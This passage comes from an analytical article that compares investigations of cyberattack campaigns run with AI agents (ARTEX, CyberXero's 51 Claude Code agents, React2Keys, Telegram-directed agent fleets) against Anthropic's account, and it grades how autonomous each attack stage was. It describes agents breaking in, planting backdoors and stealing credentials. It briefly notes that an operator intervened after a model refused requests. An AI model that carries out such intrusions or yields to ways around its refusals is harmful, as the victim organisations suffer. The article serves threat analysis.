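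Microsoft is well placed to see this because it owns GitHub and runs the cloud service where the agents were acting. In its summary, Microsoft identifies the framework but not the model it used.

The search is the less impressive part. In the ShinyHunters case, frkoo used conventional software to find secrets in 1.8 million apps. The next step calls for more judgement, because the agent has to find out whether an application can read, for example, every mailbox in a company or only a shared calendar. Microsoft sums up what the agents then did as "a variety of subsequent actions".

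The step between finding the secrets and entering the organisations matters most for autonomy. Somebody may have read through the secrets and picked the organisations worth entering. Or the agents may have used whatever they found, in which case the victims were determined by developers' mistakes and the agents' search. Microsoft's summary says that the agents acted on behalf of the attackers, which is consistent with either possibility.

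Microsoft's other posts on ARTEX suggest that many of its users still run their own attacks. *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (Microsoft, 2026) names six groups that abused the framework "to accelerate their existing workflows". Four of them have names that Microsoft reserves for Chinese or North Korean state groups. The six groups presumably had people running these workflows before they used ARTEX, and may well have kept some of them on the work.

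One of the six, Storm-0940, was behind a separate supply-chain attack in October involving the software company ConnectWise. The title of Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) calls the attack AI-driven, which suggests that the AI was in charge, but Microsoft's description says that ARTEX helped the group accelerate it, which suggests that the group was.

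According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, agents in the October campaign tried to sign in at more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants. That figure counts every tenant they tried, whether or not they got in. Some of the group's attacks gained privileged access in under three hours, about as fast as the quickest case in Anthropic's report.

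### CyberXero's two campaigns

SOCRadar, a security company, found a server on which an attacker had left a working folder open to anyone. The folder held AI session logs, the configurations of the agents, attack tools and stolen data, as The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports. SOCRadar calls the attacker CyberXero and describes a Russian-speaking initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into organisations and sells the access to others. (Neither the language nor the motive ties CyberXero to GTG-50020.)

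CyberXero had been active since at least July 2026 and ran two campaigns at once. One, which SOCRadar calls "global, automated", targeted online shops and websites built with WordPress. The other, which it calls "curated, manual", targeted Ukrainian energy companies and other critical infrastructure.

The operator used Claude Code to run 51 specialised agents for scanning, combining exploits, reconnaissance and work after a break-in. PentAGI, the public framework, helped prepare malicious files and carry out attacks through an AI provider's API.

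In one automated run, CyberXero scanned 4,708 targets and confirmed access to the administration panels of 429 WordPress sites, or about 9%. The run then installed 32 backdoors in 61 seconds. That is too fast for a person to approve each one, so any human decision came before the run or between its stages. It is unclear why only 32 of the 429 sites got a backdoor. The other attempts may have failed, or the operator may have picked from the list the sites that a buyer would pay for.

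The more than 628,000 stolen records came from four Ukrainian organisations, and most seem to have come from one. Пушкар (2026), in *Витік даних 628 тис. українців*, gives a figure of 564,000 subscribers of the Kharkiv heating network, which would be about 90% of the total. A heating provider in Kharkiv was among the targets of the manual campaign, so most of the headline total probably came from the part of the operation where a person was most involved.

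The title of Paganini (2026), *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records*, makes it sound as if the agents took the records by themselves, but according to its summary, CyberXero used the agents "to support" its attacks. "Manual" work may also have involved AI. An operator could have used some of the same 51 agents on the heating network and told them what to do at each step.

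The split makes commercial sense because losing access to an online shop would hurt CyberXero far less than losing access to one of Ukraine's few energy companies.

Much of the run failed, including its attempts to find a way into the administration panels of about 4,280 targets. The operator exposed the whole operation by leaving the folder open. A model refused some requests, and the operator had to intervene to keep the work going. Anthropic's accounts of the five campaigns do not include this human step. SOCRadar has confirmed break-ins in Poland, China and the Netherlands, and the campaign was still running when SOCRadar published its findings in October.

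### Fifty thousand credentials in ten days

CloudSEK's *React2Keys*, published on 30 November, is the original investigation behind the reports of 50,000 stolen logins. Of the four campaigns, this one has the most victims and probably the weakest evidence that AI agents ran it.

*AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026) reports that CloudSEK got into the attackers' infrastructure and recovered a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data, a folder of results for each victim and a toolkit of more than 900,000 files. The campaign ran from 9 to 19 November. It hit somewhat over 400 organisations; the more than 19,000 "victims" in CloudSEK's title are servers. The stolen credentials include many keys that programs use, so "logins" describes them only loosely.

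The attackers broke in through a known flaw in software for building websites. It was about a year old, and the victims hadn't installed the fix. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports that a new website could be on the attackers' list within minutes of going online, and that CloudSEK found no focus on any industry or region. Nobody had time to consider whether a given company was worth attacking. A person presumably chose the flaw, and the victims were whoever hadn't fixed it.

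CloudSEK calls the operation "fully automated", Faisal writes that AI did "much of the work", and ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) calls it "largely automated, AI-assisted". All three could be right, since an ordinary script could handle 19,000 servers in ten days, or about 80 an hour.

AIAIAI.FYI's *React2Keys campaign stole 50,000+ credentials from 19,000 hosts via React2Shell flaw* (2026) says that the attacker used AI services to test stolen keys, but conventional software can do that too. AI may have done something harder, such as writing the 900,000-file toolkit or repairing it when it broke. That would be an important contribution to the campaign, but much of that work would count as preparation.

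*An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that victims paid for most of the operation, and CloudSEK says the attackers used stolen resources for further attacks. AIAIAI.FYI gives Claude Code access tokens as an example of what a thief can use to run up bills. Victims therefore have reason to check their accounts, but the example doesn't establish that Claude was the model used in this campaign.

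The log records what the attackers took, so it can't show how many servers they tried and failed to enter.

### The scorecard for the four campaigns

The grades are based on the investigators' summaries and press accounts, which are shorter than Anthropic's descriptions of its cases, so the full investigations may support firmer grades. CyberXero has two columns in the table.

| Question | Search for secrets (Microsoft) | Six-hour campaign (Google) | CyberXero, worldwide | CyberXero, Ukraine | React2Keys (CloudSEK) |
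|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Person | Not stated (software found the servers) |
| Who did the reconnaissance? | AI directed step by step or AI given a goal (not stated which) | AI given a goal | AI given a goal | Person, perhaps with AI's help | Not stated (agents or scripts) |
| Who got in? | AI directed step by step or AI given a goal (not stated which) | Not stated (first victim); AI given a goal (the rest) | AI given a goal | Person, perhaps with AI's help | Not stated (agents or scripts) |
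| Who took the data? | Not stated | AI given a goal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated (agents or scripts) |
| Who reviewed the results? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated (software or AI tested the keys) |
| Who used or sold them? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The grades for CyberXero's worldwide campaign are based on the assumption that the 51 agents did the scanning and the break-ins. If the run against 4,708 targets was an ordinary script that Claude had helped to write, both grades would change to "not stated". In the six-hour campaign, no unattended run during the theft can have lasted more than six hours, and the operator may have checked on it sooner.

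### Agreement and disagreement with Anthropic

The outside investigators agree with Anthropic most closely on the middle of an attack, where they also found agents doing reconnaissance, gaining first access and collecting credentials with little supervision. They also agree that the methods are mostly old. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers found the six-hour campaign significant for how quickly and independently agents used existing techniques, and CyberXero and React2Keys both relied on known flaws.

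The investigators also found that attackers gave valuable targets more human attention than interchangeable ones. CyberXero worked on Ukrainian energy companies by hand and automated its attacks on WordPress sites. Similarly, GTG-20006's operators directed Claude inside ministries but used a timer to renew tokens.

The accounts differ on targeting. Anthropic's statement that people choose the targets fits a spy service or a political hacktivist. It fits React2Keys badly unless choosing a flaw counts as choosing everyone who has it, which is a stretch because the attackers can't have known the names of most of the 400 organisations in advance. Anthropic's own report contains a similar case in frkoo's app search, so the disagreement is more with its general statement than with its evidence. The difference matters to a company that wonders whether it is too obscure to attack, because an attacker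 who never looks at the list of victims can't rule one out for being too small.

The evidence is mixed on whether people reviewed the results. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, reports that the attackers checked the credentials and stockpiled the valuable ones, which suggests that they had yet to decide how to use them. Google found another server, which it has not linked to the six-hour campaign, where an AI-run reconnaissance platform sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets and displayed them on a dashboard. Someone evidently meant to look at the results after the software had sorted them.

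Anthropic says the other step people have kept for themselves is making money from the attacks, but another CloudSEK investigation casts doubt on this. CloudSEK recovered transcripts of agents' sessions from a server an operator had left open. The operator sent tasks to a fleet of agents over Telegram, and the agents then carried out whole intrusions unattended. The operator had singled out some of the victims, while others were just easy to attack. The agents sent back stolen credentials, the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and income from mining cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

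A thief with stolen customer records has to find a buyer or negotiate a ransom, while cryptocurrency mining earns money without either. Anthropic's five groups mostly stole data, which is harder to turn into money or intelligence without a person, so its finding about this step may depend partly on what those groups chose to steal.
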